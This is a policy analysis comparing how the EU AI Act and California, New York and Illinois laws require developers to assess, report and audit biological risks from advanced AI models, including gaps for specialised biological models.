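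The state columns below are based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
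| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations | As California | As California |
| Developers with full duties | Any that supply the EU market | Those with revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
| Who assesses biological risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission can also test | The developer | The developer | The developer; an auditor checks compliance |
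| What the developer discloses | A full report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where needed | A public framework and summaries of its assessments; risks from internal use go to the state emergency office | As California, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As California, but to the state emergency agency, plus a redacted audit report |
| When it must reassess | Under the Code, at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions | For each new or substantially modified model; it reviews its framework yearly | As California | As California, plus a yearly audit |
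| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalty | Up to 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | As New York |

### What counts as a catastrophe

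The three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One listed route is expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition covers much smaller attacks than Righetti's model does, which included only epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths.

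The definition excludes information that anyone could get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model, which resembles how uplift trials compare AI with other sources. But it is unclear whether the exclusion applies when a model assembles an answer from facts scattered across dozens of papers. Novices in the computer-based trial did far better with AI than with the internet, so a broad reading of the exclusion could leave out much of the uplift that researchers have measured.

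### Europe can test the model itself

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulating misuse, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. Every developer that signs the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Signatories set their own criteria for an acceptable risk, but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

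The Code also requires developers to use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people have the expertise.

Outside evaluators must get "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that means. According to Charnock and colleagues, it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" methods, which they match to their three access levels. They suggest that putting questions to the model and reading its answers might be enough for a minor update. A model with a significant jump in ability would call for grey-box access, which includes the probabilities behind its answers, and one with a step change would call for white-box access.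 The scale is sensible, but it is the researchers' proposal and does not bind the Commission or the companies. A developer and an evaluator could both cite the Code in good faith and disagree about whether a week of ordinary access was enough.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It therefore doesn't have to accept a company's own conclusion that the biological risk is low. But it would need biologists and secure facilities to assess the risk better than the company did, and it is too early to know how often it will use these powers.

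The possible fines are also much larger than in America. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about half an hour of that company's revenue, so bad publicity or a lawsuit may worry it more.

### What the states leave to the developer

Under all three state laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests for those abilities and responds to the results. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this summary on the day of release, so officials and outside scientists may have no time to object beforehand.

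The laws don't list what a summary of a biological test must contain, so a developer could presumably comply without giving a sample question, the number of experts in the baseline or the score that would have changed its decision. New York may be able to fix this without new legislation, because its office can consider further reporting requirements, such as some of the criteria in the STREAM reporting standard.

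Developers also help decide when a change requires a new report. Each framework must explain how the company determines that a model is "substantially modified". GPT-Rosalind-6 had the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refused far fewer hazardous questions. Companies might differ on whether such a change is substantial.

The state offices that receive reports handle emergencies in California, financial services in New York, and emergencies and homeland security in Illinois. None of them is a health agency. They could hire or borrow biologists, but the laws don't require it.

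ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to find violations. SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A biologist elsewhere in the company who noticed a problem would have to depend on more general laws.

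### Keeping a promise and making a safe model

Illinois requires an annual audit. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, and assess the developer's internal controls. This is different from judging whether the model is acceptably safe.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add biological filters if novices with its model succeed at certain laboratory tasks at least three times as often as novices with only the internet. In a trial with 200 people in each group, 20 succeed with only the internet (10 per cent) and 56 succeed with the model (28 per cent). The success rate is 2.8 times as high, just below the threshold, so the developer releases the model without filters and publishes an accurate summary.

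An auditor would pass the developer, because it had set a threshold, run the test it promised, acted on the result and reported it honestly.

Suppose a government panel has decided that, without filters, a gain of more than 10 percentage points is unacceptable. The gain in the trial is 18 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10.5 to 25.5. The whole interval is above the panel's limit, so the model fails. The auditor and the panel agree on the facts, but only the panel has considered whether a threefold increase was a reasonable threshold.

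The developer could raise its threshold to a fourfold increase before the next model. Under the state laws, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but no official could reject the change just because the justification was weak. The main limit on the developer is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

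A company can also fail an audit when its model is harmless, for instance by missing one of the monthly tests it promised. A company that promised to test "as appropriate" would be much harder to catch breaking its promise. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to promise less. New York's law may reduce this problem a little, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

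Compliance audits are still useful because they can reveal that a test never took place or that managers ignored a warning, which outsiders could hardly discover from a system card. But the public could easily mistake a clean audit for a finding that the model is safe.

### Who audits the auditors?

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced AI models, but those specialists need not know any biology.

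The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state can ask for access, but the law lets the developer redact that copy too, to protect trade secrets or public safety. The officials who enforce the law might therefore never see the passage about a biological test that they most need to check.

Annual audits are also infrequent compared with the release of new models. A model released just after one audit could be in use for almost a year before the next, and its developer may have replaced it by then.

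California has approached the problem from the other side, by regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026 it enacted two laws:

- *SB 813* gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system.
- *AB 1405* requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

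In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney called his bill, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment. His office also described it as voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to use an independent assessment organisation.

An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. If an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes both this draft and the final version, under which an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. Dropping the presumption made the law safer, because a lenient certifier could otherwise have protected a careless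 company, but it also gave developers less reason to volunteer.

California's verification organisations could come closer to judging safety than Illinois's auditors, because they must have expertise in assessing risk itself. But an Illinois developer will need its first audit a year before California's register has to exist. New York will have neither arrangement. Legislators removed a requirement for third-party auditors from the original bill before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

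### Agreements without penalties

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, but California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The accord could still have some effect, because companies may be embarrassed to abandon a public promise. The accord could also spread good practice to states that have no AI law.

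A pledge that companies are free to abandon is unlikely to replace the Illinois law. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits.

Government specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models directly, which the state laws don't provide for. The center's remit includes biosecurity, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers and can't block a release based on what it finds. A company could pass its state audit without giving the center a model to test.

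The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models for biological risk, but no British law requires developers to submit them or to act on the results.

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are mainly about content. They require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The national *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk, but it is non-binding guidance.

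### The biological models outside the rules

All three state laws apply only to a "foundation model", which has to be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It must also have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The fullest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most specialised biological models fail at least two of these tests:

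| Model | Position under the state laws | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Outside | Its training took about one 33,000th of the compute, and it does one kind of task |
| A university's genome model | Outside | It is usually too small and too specialised, and New York also exempts academic research at its own universities |
| A DNA model above 10²⁶ operations (invented) | Probably outside | Its data and output are not general |
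| A language model above 10²⁶ operations from a company with revenue of $100 million (invented) | Partly covered | The company must publish basic facts and report incidents, but not its biological assessments |
| A small open-weight language model that someone has trained on virology papers (invented) | Outside | It is below the compute limit |

The third row shows that lowering the compute limit wouldn't be enough. Even a limit of zero wouldn't cover a model that only designs proteins, because it isn't general-purpose. Compute also doesn't predict biological danger well.

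The revenue test also works with a delay. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a "large" developer until 2028, even if it released its most dangerous model in 2027.

Europe's rules have a similar gap. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk below 10²⁵ operations, so it has more flexibility than the states, but the model must still be general-purpose. The AI Act also exempts models that a developer makes and uses only for scientific research.

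The state laws only partly cover an AI agent that operates a design tool. They exclude harm that a language model causes together with other software unless the language model contributed materially. If it did, its developer would have to consider the combination, but the developer of the design tool would have no duties, even if the tool had supplied the dangerous ability.

### Arguments about the limits

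California's legislators had good reason to want to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which few university laboratories could afford for one model. Such a fixed cost would favour the largest companies and might lead small teams to stop publishing useful tools. Academic research also depends on sharing code and parameters so that others can check results and build on them. Requiring a legal review before each release would slow down much harmless work.

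Thresholds based on revenue and compute also make the law easier to apply. A developer knows its revenue and can estimate its compute before training begins, but it may not learn whether a model has a dangerous biological ability until someone tests it.

The case against the limits is that a small organisation can build a dangerous tool. Sherwood-Randall and McQuade (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that AI-enabled design, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors abilities that only state programmes once had. An engineered virus would be just as harmful whether its designer used a model from a company worth billions or from a group of six researchers.

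The California legislature accepted part of this argument. It found that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, might pose a catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. But this finding also concerns foundation models. Each year from January 2027, a state department will recommend updates to the law's definitions to keep them matched to frontier foundation models. It could recommend a different compute limit, but its task does not cover specialised biological models.

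The cost argument is strongest against making every laboratory pay for a full trial, and much weaker against a short initial screen. A developer could answer a few questions about what its model is designed to do and whether its training data included dangerous viruses. Only the few tools that raised concern would need a specialist review, and the government could pay when a developer had little revenue, so that the review still took place.
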